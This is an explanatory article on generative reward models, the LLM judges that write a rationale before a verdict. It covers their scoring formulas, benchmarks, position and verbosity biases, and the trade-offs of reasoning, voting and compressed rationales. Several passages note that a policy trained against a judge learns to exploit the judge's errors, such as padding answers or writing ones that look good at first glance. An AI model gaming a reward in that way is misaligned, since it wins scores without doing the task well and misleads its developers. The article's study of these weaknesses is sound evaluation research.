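# Generative reward models: how the style of a judge's written reasoning affects its verdicts

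## What a generative reward model does and how it is scored

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that grades the answers of other language models and writes out its reasons before it gives the grade. Developers use one to pick the best of several answers or to supply the reward when they train another model. The written reasons are called the rationale, and the final decision is called the verdict. The scalar reward model, an older and still common alternative, gives an answer a single number without any reasons.

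### Why training needs a reward

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This objective doesn't favor a helpful answer over a useless one that is equally likely to appear on the internet. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called its reward.

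A short program can score some tasks by running code against tests or comparing a final number with the known answer. Nobody can write such a program for "a clear and friendly explanation of inflation". *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) attributes the spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to this difficulty. In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy (the model that writes the answers) then trains against the reward model, so nobody has to read each new answer. As a result, the policy also learns to satisfy the reward model's errors.

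### How a scalar reward model learns from pairs

The training data consist of prompts, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. To get from such pairs to a number per answer, most scalar reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

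$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4.5 means nothing by itself. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score until the model predicts the human choices well. The model is an ordinary language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number.

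*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that a public scalar reward model gave to three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy made wrong by replacing the word "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer, padded with text about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. The padding raised the score by 0.19, far more than the 0.01 lost to the factual error. By the formula, the correct answer beats the short wrong answer with probability $\sigma(0.01) \approx 0.502$ and the padded one with probability $\sigma(-0.18) \approx 0.455$.

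A reader can't tell from the score of 4.66 that length was the reason for it. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list this opacity among the main weaknesses of scalar models. They add that pretraining taught the network to continue text, whereas the new last layer uses it to produce a score, and that this mismatch can distort what the network learned and make it perform worse on unfamiliar data.

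### A rationale, then a verdict

A judge keeps the network's original job, which is writing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, the paper that introduces a judge named Mix-GRM, put the operation in one line. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, the judge $\mathcal{M}$ produces a rationale $c$ and then a verdict $v$:

$$(c, v) = \mathcal{M}(y_A, y_B \mid x).$$

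The explanation $c$ can affect the verdict $v$ only because the model writes it first. A language model writes from left to right, and every token it has written becomes input for the next, so all of $c$ is part of the input when the model produces $v$.

Verdicts come in three formats, of which the pairwise choice is the most common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompt that many later projects borrowed. Under this prompt, the judge writes a short comparison of two answers and then gives its verdict as A or B for the winner or C for a tie, which a few lines of code can extract. The layout has hardly changed since. In October 2026, all seven judges that *EnGRICH* (2026) compares still write a critique and then choose A or B.

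The judge can also score one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 10. This scales better, because scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 120. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between two answers, and that they probably shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

The remaining format, used by verifiers for mathematics, is a verdict of correct or incorrect. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, illustrates it with the question "Is the answer correct?", to which the model replies yes or no.

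Reading the verdict off the text throws away some information, since "A" looks the same whether the judge was nearly certain or nearly indifferent. The token probabilities keep it. Before a language model emits a token it assigns a raw score $q$ to every token in its vocabulary, and Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual way to turn two of those into a reward:

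$$r = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}.$$

If the raw scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the reward is 0.82. This is the Bradley-Terry expression again, applied to two tokens instead of two answers. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) do the same for pairwise choices by comparing the probabilities of the two tokens that name the answers, either with no rationale or after the model has written one. They also describe how to get a graded verdict from text alone, by sampling many rationales for the same pair and counting the votes. If 24 of 32 rationales end in A, the judge's preference for A is 0.75.

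### Preference tasks and correctness tasks

Zhang and colleagues divide judging tasks into two kinds, following the PPE benchmark. In a preference task, the reference label records which answer people liked better. For example, one MT-Bench question asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Two posts can both be accurate and fluent, and only the readers' choice determines which one wins.

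In a correctness task, the label records which answer is objectively right, regardless of which one readers prefer. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which someone buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 had to judge answers of $115 and $295. In its rationale, it calculated the three subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and chose that answer. When asked the question without the two answers, GPT-4 got $280.

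A perfect judge would score 100% on tasks that test correctness but less on tasks that test preference, because people's preferences differ. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some older preference test sets at only 60 to 70% for this reason. A score of 65% may therefore be poor on arithmetic but close to the maximum on chat.

It is not always easy to tell a matter of taste from a matter of correctness. Mahan and colleagues show an item in which the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names two, and the other names three with a little more detail. The label favors the shorter answer because the user asked for two, though the preference can look like a matter of taste. An untrained judge praised the extra detail and picked the wrong answer.

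### From Constitutional AI to trained judges

Using one model to grade another by written criteria goes back to Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. According to Mahan and colleagues, a language model generated and selected answers by following a fixed list of principles, the "constitution", and its labels replaced human labels for harmlessness. The model identified harmful content better when it first reasoned step by step.

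A year later, Zheng and colleagues measured how often such grades agree with people's. They collected answers from six models to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and had both GPT-4 and 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, compare them. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with humans more than 80% of the time, the same level as between humans, but that figure covers only the clearer cases, where both judges named a winner. On the first turn, GPT-4 and humans agreed on 85% of these comparisons, while two humans agreed on 81%. When ties and self-contradictory verdicts are included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between two humans, where guessing would give 33%.

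GPT-4 was an off-the-shelf chat model prompted to act as a judge. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open model, to judge, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They reported promising preliminary results. Two 2024 papers focused on trained judges. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built a hybrid that writes a critique and then predicts a scalar score from it. On RewardBench, it beat classic scalar models by 4.65 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter base and by 5.84 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. Two months later, Mahan and colleagues dropped the scalar head. Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned from its own rationales. On held-out pairs from its training source, the best version matched a Bradley-Terry model at about 74% accuracy.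 It did better than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, which neither had trained on.

### Two ways to train a judge

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Each example contains a prompt, the answers, a rationale and the right verdict, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to every token of the rationale and the verdict. Preference data usually come with labels but no rationales, so a language model has to write the rationales. Mahan and colleagues had the model write its own and, in one variant, kept only those whose verdict matched the label. A weakness of imitation here is that bad arguments that happen to reach the right verdict also go into the training set.

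Reinforcement learning does not need example rationales. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several different rationales for the same pair, each with a verdict, and a program rewards the verdicts that match the label. Training makes a rationale more probable if its verdict scored above the group's average and less probable if it scored below. Another term in the training objective keeps the judge from changing too much from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 9,000 examples and then ran GRPO on 21,000 more, for which they needed only labels. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes the same yes-or-no reward for a judge of stories.

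This reward is called verdict-only because it depends on whether the verdict matches the label, and no one grades the rationale. The judge first learns from labels through reinforcement learning with this reward, and a policy may later learn from the judge in a separate round of reinforcement learning.

### What the benchmarks contain

Researchers score judges the same way they score scalar reward models, by accuracy, which is the share of items on which the verdict agrees with the reference label. How good a given accuracy is depends on how many answers the judge chooses between and where the labels come from. The chance column below shows the accuracy of random guessing.

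| Benchmark | Contents | Where the labels come from | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985 pairs: chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning | Pairs with human verification | 50% |
| RM-Bench (2024) | 1,327 prompts, each with right and wrong answers in three styles: chat, safety, math, code | Human annotators, unit tests, known answers | 50% |
| RMB (2024) | Over 18,000 pairs plus best-of-N lists, from 49 scenarios | Scores by GPT-4 | 50% on pairs, 25% or less on lists |
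| PPE (2024) | One half on correctness, one half on human preference | Right answers; human choices | 50% on pairs |
| JudgeBench (2024) | Pairs of answers, one of them objectively right | Right answers | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865 prompts, nearly all with four answers: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, focus, ties | Programs, model checks and manual checks, by domain | 25%, except on ties |

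RewardBench mixes easy and hard material. Its reasoning section pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and human-written math solutions with flawed ones from a model. Part of the chat section pairs responses from GPT-4-Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Liu and colleagues object to pairing a strong model with a weak one because a reward model can pick the better response by recognizing the strong model's style, without checking the content.

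In RM-Bench, a single model writes both the right and the wrong answer for most prompts. Each answer comes in three versions (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style. In "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer does. Skywork-Reward, a leading scalar model of 2024, scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the more elaborate style was pulling the model toward wrong answers.

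RMB scores need a more careful reading because the benchmark's labels come from GPT-4. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took real user prompts, collected answers from 14 models, and had GPT-4 score each answer on a five-point scale. They then checked a sample against three human annotators, who agreed with GPT-4's ordering on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A judge that scores 85% on RMB therefore agrees with GPT-4 more often than the annotators did, and it is not clear that the last ten points are an improvement. The best-of-N lists are stricter than the pairs because the judge must place the winner above all of the two or more losers in the list. GPT-4o, the top model overall in 2024, picked correctly in 81.5% of helpfulness pairs but passed only 63.9% of the lists.

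*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) builds the same strictness into its main score. It pairs one right answer with three wrong ones, mostly for human prompts that no earlier benchmark contains, and reports that models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The Ties domain instead uses prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score all the right answers above all the wrong ones, without a strong preference among the right ones. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the 160 prompts on precise instructions count as much as the 495 on focus.

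Papers run this benchmark in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. Malik and colleagues tested every generative model with two prompts, one asking for the best of four answers and one asking for a rating of each answer separately, and reported the higher score. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the four answers, asks for the best, and leaves out Ties because a single choice does not fit it. Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as pairwise accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%.

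Judges have the most room to improve on PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash both score above 90% on the two RewardBenches and on RM-Bench, but 69.0% and 76.4% on PPE. Disagreement among the people whose preferences make up half of PPE may explain part of the gap.

### Position bias and the order-swap test

The order in which a judge reads two answers can by itself decide the verdict. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order. Both times, GPT-4 wrote that the first answer was more detailed and chose it. Either rationale would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

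This is position bias, and the test for it is to run every pair twice, once in each order. If the judge names the same answer both times, or declares a tie both times, the verdict is consistent. If it names whichever answer came first, or whichever came second, it is inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues ran the test on 80 pairs of deliberately similar answers. Their percentages for GPT-4 convert to these counts:

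| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict both times | 52 | 65% |
| Favored the first position | 24 | 30% |
| Favored the second position | 4 | 5% |

GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46.2% of the pairs and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. These models date from 2023, and the answers in each pair were so alike that even people sometimes could not tell them apart, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current judge flips on answers that clearly differ. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the two quantities in the table position consistency, which is the share of stable verdicts, and preference fairness, which describes the position that unstable verdicts favor. The preferred position can vary even for the same model. The survey reports that ChatGPT prefers the second position, while Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch,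 leaned heavily toward the first.

The simplest remedy is to declare a winner only when the verdicts in both orders agree and to count the rest as ties, which would turn 28 of GPT-4's 80 verdicts into ties. A stricter scoring rule gives credit only when the verdict is right in both orders. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% and one that always picks the first answer scores zero, whereas both would score about 50% if each pair were judged once in shuffled order. Developers can also use the swap to filter training data. *Rewarding Creativity* keeps a machine-labeled example only if several models agree on the verdict and the verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped.

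A judge can pass the test and still be wrong, by picking the same wrong answer twice. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by putting three sample judgments in the prompt. They left the samples out of their main experiments, partly because of the cost and partly because they could not tell whether the samples had introduced a new bias.

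## Deciding whether the judge should reason, and how much

A builder first has to decide whether the judge writes nothing, a short rationale or a long one before its verdict. A bare verdict takes one token, while a rationale usually takes hundreds. In *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a judge that checks both answers against a list of principles wrote about 660 tokens for an average pair of chat answers. During reinforcement learning the judge grades every answer the policy writes, so these tokens add up quickly.

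Many current models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out long reasoning before the visible answer. Researchers can measure the value of a long rationale fairly easily by switching this mode off and changing nothing else. The value of a short rationale is harder to isolate, because a judge with thinking switched off usually still writes a few sentences.

### One token against a full rationale

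In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to judge either with or without reasoning. In its fast mode, the model outputs its verdict, A or B, as the first token and gives no rationale. Adding the word "tie" to the end of the prompt switches it to its slow mode, in which it reasons before choosing.

Reasoning raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.9% on RewardBench, from 80.3% to 88.2% on RM-Bench and from 65.1% to 72.4% on JudgeBench. Some of this gain may come from extra training, since the slow mode (with reasoning) had its own round of reinforcement learning that built on the training of the fast mode (without reasoning).

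A judge can reach similar scores without writing a rationale. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same Qwen3-8B, averages 83.2% on the three benchmarks, against 84.2% for the slow mode. It is slightly ahead on RewardBench and JudgeBench but behind on RM-Bench, the test of misleading style, by 82.6% to 88.2%. However, it needed 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 training examples. A builder with that much data can get most of the accuracy without generating rationales, except on RM-Bench.

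Wu and colleagues interpret RM-Bench differently. In their comparison of open models, scalar models do better on the easy cases and generative models do better on the hard ones, which they liken to intuition and deliberation in people. But the right answer in an "easy" case is also the more elaborate one, so a model that favors long, formatted answers will do well on those cases and badly on the hard ones. The scalar models' lead on easy cases may therefore reflect a bias toward elaborate answers rather than an ability to judge simple questions.

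### The same judge with thinking on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing every pair of responses in both orders. They kept the prompt the same and changed only whether thinking was on. The table gives accuracy in percent with thinking off, then on.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
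|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

When the 4B judge reasons, its average score rises by 10.5 points, and nearly all of the gain comes from Chat Hard and Reasoning. It had little room to improve on ordinary chat. The 0.6B judge scored below 50%, the level of random guessing, on Chat Hard and Safety whether it reasoned or not. It may be too weak for a rationale to help it there.

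Thinking also made some correct verdicts wrong. On 22.5% of Chat Hard items, the 4B judge was right only with thinking, and on 4.0% it was right only without it. On ordinary chat the shares were 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking made about two verdicts wrong for every three it corrected.

On Safety, the 4B judge scored 95.3% with a written rubric and 87.7% with thinking. This gap overstates the rubric's advantage, because the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and the one for dangerous requests gives refusal as the correct behavior. A judge in ordinary use would have to work out whether a request calls for a refusal.

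Thinking also helped in other languages. On a 20% sample of M-RewardBench, a version of the benchmark in 23 languages, it raised the 4B judge's average from 75.6% to 84.5%. It again brought no gain on ordinary chat.

#### What thinking costs

Jayarao and colleagues estimate that thinking raised the 4B judge's total computation by a factor of 1.8, which they describe as little overhead. With thinking off, most of the computation goes into reading the prompt and the two answers, and that amount is the same with thinking on. The computation for writing rose four- to sevenfold. This increase affects waiting time more than the rise in the total does, because a model can read its input in parallel but has to write one token after another. The estimates come from a formula that gives the 0.6B and 4B judges the same amount of computation for reading, which can't be right, but the ratios within one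 model are probably still usable.

The same figures show that the 4B judge, with thinking off, used between a fifth and a third as much computation for writing as for reading, far more than a one-token verdict needs. The study therefore seems to compare a short rationale with a long one, and it doesn't show how much the short one helped.

#### What thinking does to bias

The researchers also altered 1,000 RewardBench items in ways that should not change the verdict. The table shows how often the 4B judge's verdict stayed the same.

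| Bias | What the researchers changed | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swapped the two answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Bandwagon | Added that 90% of people think one answer is better | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Identity | Named an answer's author as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Diversity | Gave an answer's author a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Distraction | Added an irrelevant remark, such as that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
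| Verbosity | Had another model pad the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

On average, thinking reduced the effect of every bias. Padding remained the most effective trick and still changed about one verdict in six with thinking on. On Chat Hard, however, naming the author swayed the judge slightly more often with thinking than without it.

Part of this robustness follows from accuracy. When a judge flips its verdict after a swap, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a judge with accuracy $a$ over both orders must be consistent on at least $2a - 1$ of the pairs. For the thinking judge, whose accuracy on Reasoning was 96.1%, this minimum is 92.2%, and the measured consistency was 96.4%. A judge that identifies the right answer is less likely to rely on position, so the table is not evidence of a separate ability to resist bias.

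### Larger judges gain less

None of those judges had more than 4 billion parameters. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison at 8 billion parameters and at 32 to 38 billion. Its judges compare two answers to a question about an image, on one principle at a time, such as clarity or freedom from invented details. InternVL3.5 has a thinking switch, while Qwen3-VL comes as two separately trained models, one of which thinks. The table again shows accuracy in percent without and then with thinking.

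| Judge | Open-ended tasks | Verifiable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 → 61.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 → 60.6 | 56.9 → 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 |

Both 8B judges improved everywhere, and more on the verifiable tasks, while the larger judges' scores hardly changed. The verifiable half contains only 425 judgments, so the 38B judge's loss of 1.6 points amounts to about seven judgments and may be noise. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large judges have already absorbed what a long rationale would add. The prompt supports a more modest explanation. Every judge has to write a detailed justification before its verdict, and that may be enough for a large judge.

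The "verifiable" tasks are math problems, science problems and puzzles, but the researchers kept only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. Human annotators then decided which answer had the clearer or more concise reasoning. So the table shows that thinking helps small judges assess other models' reasoning, which is a different skill from finding the right answer.

The Qwen3 results don't fully fit the rule that small judges gain most from thinking. On Chat Hard, the gain grew with model size, from 2 points at 0.6B to 14 at 1.7B and 19 at 4B. A judge may need a certain level of ability to use a long rationale, and may no longer need one past some higher level. This is only a guess at how to reconcile the two studies, which use different tasks and models.

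### When only taste separates the answers

Most of these benchmarks mix taste with correctness. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate taste in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in eight genres, from poetry to functional documents. Twenty models wrote the texts, and a filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart.

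The texts are less closely matched than that description suggests. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones. The scoring guide also gives one point to a text that is in the wrong language or uses awkward words, and neither is purely a matter of taste.

Even so, most judges did badly. Four scalar models averaged 52.7% and fourteen prompted language models averaged 53.9%, where guessing would score 50%. The abstract contrasts these figures with 81.8% for "generative reward models that produce explicit reasoning chains". But the 81.8% belongs to a single judge in a single language. The study tested three such judges, all from a family called RM-R1:

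| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

These six figures average about 65%, which is still well above the scalar average. But the best scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, matching or beating two of the three.

All three RM-R1 judges reason before they choose, so reasoning alone cannot explain a 25-point gap between them. The starting model is a more likely cause. The best judge was built from an ordinary chat model, and the other two from models that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Yuan and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they tested 7B judges of both kinds on eight sets of chat and instruction-following tasks. The judge built from a chat model scored 66.4%, and the other scored 58.6%. Earlier training in long reasoning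 apparently did not improve these judges' judgment, and may have harmed it.

The results for prompted judges give little support to reasoning either. OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without a reasoning mode, scored 68.7%. Across all fourteen judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was 0.08. The models also differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't rule out that reasoning would help a particular model.

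Ying and colleagues' study shows that one trained judge learned these annotators' taste much better than the rest, and that a rationale by itself does not bring a judge up to that level. They conclude that judging taste may require intermediate reasoning, but their data don't establish this. They don't report the obvious test, which would be to run the 81.8% judge without its rationale.

The paper reports identical English results for two scalar models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average, which is probably a copying error. Dropping one of the two models would raise the scalar average only to 53.5%. The paper also stresses that accuracy varies widely between genres, but the extremes it cites, 18.2% and 81.8%, both come from Chinese poetry. Nearly every score in that genre is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that it has only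 11 pairs, of which one model got two right and another got nine.

### How a rationale can narrow the judge's scores

Reasoning can also do harm through the information lost when a judge's probabilities are reduced to a single verdict. A judge asked for a score from 1 to 10 assigns a probability to each score. Suppose it gives answer P a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer Q a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The answers tie if we compare their most likely scores, which are both 7, but P wins if we compare their average scores, which are 7.4 and 6.6.

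Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that taking the average of the judge's score distribution consistently works better than taking the most likely score, whether the judge rates single answers, compares pairs or ranks lists. They also found that reasoning before the verdict can collapse the distribution's spread, which often makes the judge less accurate.

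The reason lies in how the rationale enters the calculation. For an input $x$, the judge's overall probability of a verdict $v$ is an average over all the rationales $c$ it might write:

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(v \mid c, x).$$

A judge that has just written "a solid answer with minor gaps, worth a 7" will put nearly all its probability on 7. The token probabilities at that point give $P(v \mid c, x)$ for that one rationale, so they no longer reflect the doubt that could have led to an 8. In the example, P and Q would both score 7.0, even though the judge could distinguish them before it started writing.

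The harm depends on how the builder uses the output. A sharp verdict is fine if the judge only has to pick the better of two clearly different answers, but the lost spread matters if the answers are close or the judge's scores serve as graded rewards. The equation also suggests a remedy, the repeated sampling that Mahan and colleagues use, which takes several times the compute.

### One long rationale or several votes

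A majority vote is the simplest way to combine several rationales. Suppose a judge is right 65% of the time and casts five votes on a pair. If the votes are independent, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.65)^3(0.35)^2 + 5(0.65)^4(0.35) + (0.65)^5 = 0.336 + 0.312 + 0.116 \approx 0.76.$$

If the votes' errors are independent, taking the majority of five would raise accuracy from 65% to about 76%. Accuracy would stay at 65% if all five votes were always right or wrong together.

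Real votes come from one model reading one pair, so they tend to be wrong together. If half the pairs are easy, with each vote right 90% of the time, and half are misleading, with each vote right 40% of the time, the average is again 65%. The majority of five is right on 99% of the easy pairs but only 32% of the misleading ones, for a total of 65.4%. Voting makes the judge return its usual verdict on a pair more consistently, even when that verdict is wrong.

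In a real case with the same starting accuracy, Yuan and colleagues' 8B text judge averaged 65.0% across eight sets of tasks with one vote and 68.1% with five. That gain is about a quarter of what independent votes would give. More than half of it came from one set, the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.0%. The average gain on the other seven was 1.7 points.

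For the 4B judge of Jayarao and colleagues, thinking through one long rationale raised average accuracy by 10.5 points at 1.8 times the computation, while combining short judgments raised it by 0.9 points at three times the computation. This makes sense if the short judgments all miss the same bug or wrong step because finding it requires working through the code or proof.

A builder can also combine long rationales with voting. Xiong and colleagues tried this with several judges, measuring the share of answer pairs on which the judge was right about every principle. For their strongest judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, voting raised this share from 32.8% to 37.1% on open-ended tasks and from 53.2% to 57.9% on verifiable ones. GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, but the other judges showed no consistent trend.

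### Judges that reason only when they are unsure

A rationale adds almost nothing on easy pairs, so having the judge reason only on the others could save money and might improve accuracy. In the Qwen3 comparison, a selector that always picked the right mode would have scored 82.8% on Chat Hard, four points more than reasoning on every pair. But it is hard to recognize which pairs need reasoning before doing any.

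Wu and colleagues use the token probabilities of the fast verdict. Their judge first computes the probabilities $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ of the two verdicts, and from them two measures of confidence:

$$C^I = |p(A) - p(B)|, \qquad C^T = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{t \in T_k} -\log p(t).$$

Here $T_k$ contains the $k$ most probable tokens other than A and B. The first measure is low when the judge gives A and B similar probabilities. For example, it is 0.12 if $p(A)$ is 0.55 and $p(B)$ is 0.43. The second is low when the judge gives noticeable probability to tokens other than A and B. A token with a probability of one in a thousand contributes 6.9 to the average, and one with a probability of one in a million contributes 13.8. The judge reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds. The researchers set each threshold at the measure's average over the training items that the fast mode got right.

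With this rule, the 8B judge averaged 84.3% on the three benchmarks, compared with 84.2% when it always reasoned and 77.6% when it never did. It used 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned. The rule saved 39.1% of tokens on RewardBench, which had the easiest pairs, and 22.3% on RM-Bench. It saved only 6.2% on JudgeBench, because the judge was seldom confident enough to skip reasoning on difficult correctness tasks. The 4B version saved 19.2% of its tokens and lost 0.1 points.

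*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents E-GRM, which is built on Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. E-GRM uses agreement between answers, instead of probabilities, to decide whether to reason at length. The model gives five quick answers under varied sampling settings. If at least four agree, it returns the shared answer. Otherwise it writes several long rationales, and a small scoring model picks the best.

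Xue and colleagues measured the savings on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, so their figures describe solving problems rather than judging answers. The model skipped reasoning on 58% of the items. In the text, they report savings of 62% in waiting time and 49% in computation, but the figures in their table give smaller savings. Computation fell from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations, or 33%, and waiting time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, or 35%. The 49% seems to be the increase from 15.7 to 23.4, misreported as a reduction. Accuracy was 78.4% with the selector and 75.2% with constant reasoning. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to long rationales introducing errors into simple problems.

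Both triggers detect uncertainty, but a judge can be confident and wrong. If padding makes the worse answer look better at first glance, the fast verdict may be confident, all five quick answers may agree, and the judge will never write the rationale that could have corrected the mistake. The only loss Wu and colleagues report for the 8B judge is 0.3 points on RM-Bench, which contains many such pairs, so the problem was small in their tests. It could grow if a policy in training learned to write answers that look good at first glance.

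### Compressing the rationale

LatentGRM, which Yuan and colleagues published in October 2026, reasons about every pair but doesn't write the reasoning in words. When an ordinary model writes a rationale, it picks one token at each step and reads that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, as its next input. LatentGRM skips the choice. At step $i$ it keeps the most probable tokens, a set $S_i$, and feeds back a weighted mixture of their embeddings:

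$$z_i = \sum_{v \in S_i} \alpha_{i,v}\, E[v],$$

where $E[v]$ is the embedding of token $v$ and the weights $\alpha_{i,v}$ are the tokens' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. One mixture can carry more than one word does, and here each stands in for about eight tokens of text.

Training starts from 35,612 written rationales. An encoder first learns to turn each chunk of a rationale into one mixture, while a decoder learns to recover the rest of the rationale and the verdict from the mixtures so far. A chunk tends to end where a sentence or the discussion of a principle ends. The judge then learns to produce the mixtures itself and give a verdict after the last one.

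LatentGRM and the text judge it was compared with had the same training data and the same 8B starting model. On ordinary chat pairs, LatentGRM took 74 steps, while the text judge wrote 660 tokens. Across four sets of tasks, LatentGRM needed about a ninth as many steps and finished six to seven times faster. With five votes each, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% and the text judge 68.1%. Nearly all of this small lead comes from the Focus part of RewardBench 2, where LatentGRM is 6.4 points ahead. On the other seven sets, the two judges are level on average.

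With compression, five votes on a chat pair take about 370 steps, little more than half of what the text judge needs for one vote. Across the eight sets, the five compressed votes score 69.0%, against 65.0% for the text judge's single vote. For a builder with a fixed budget, this comparison may matter more than the one at equal numbers of votes.

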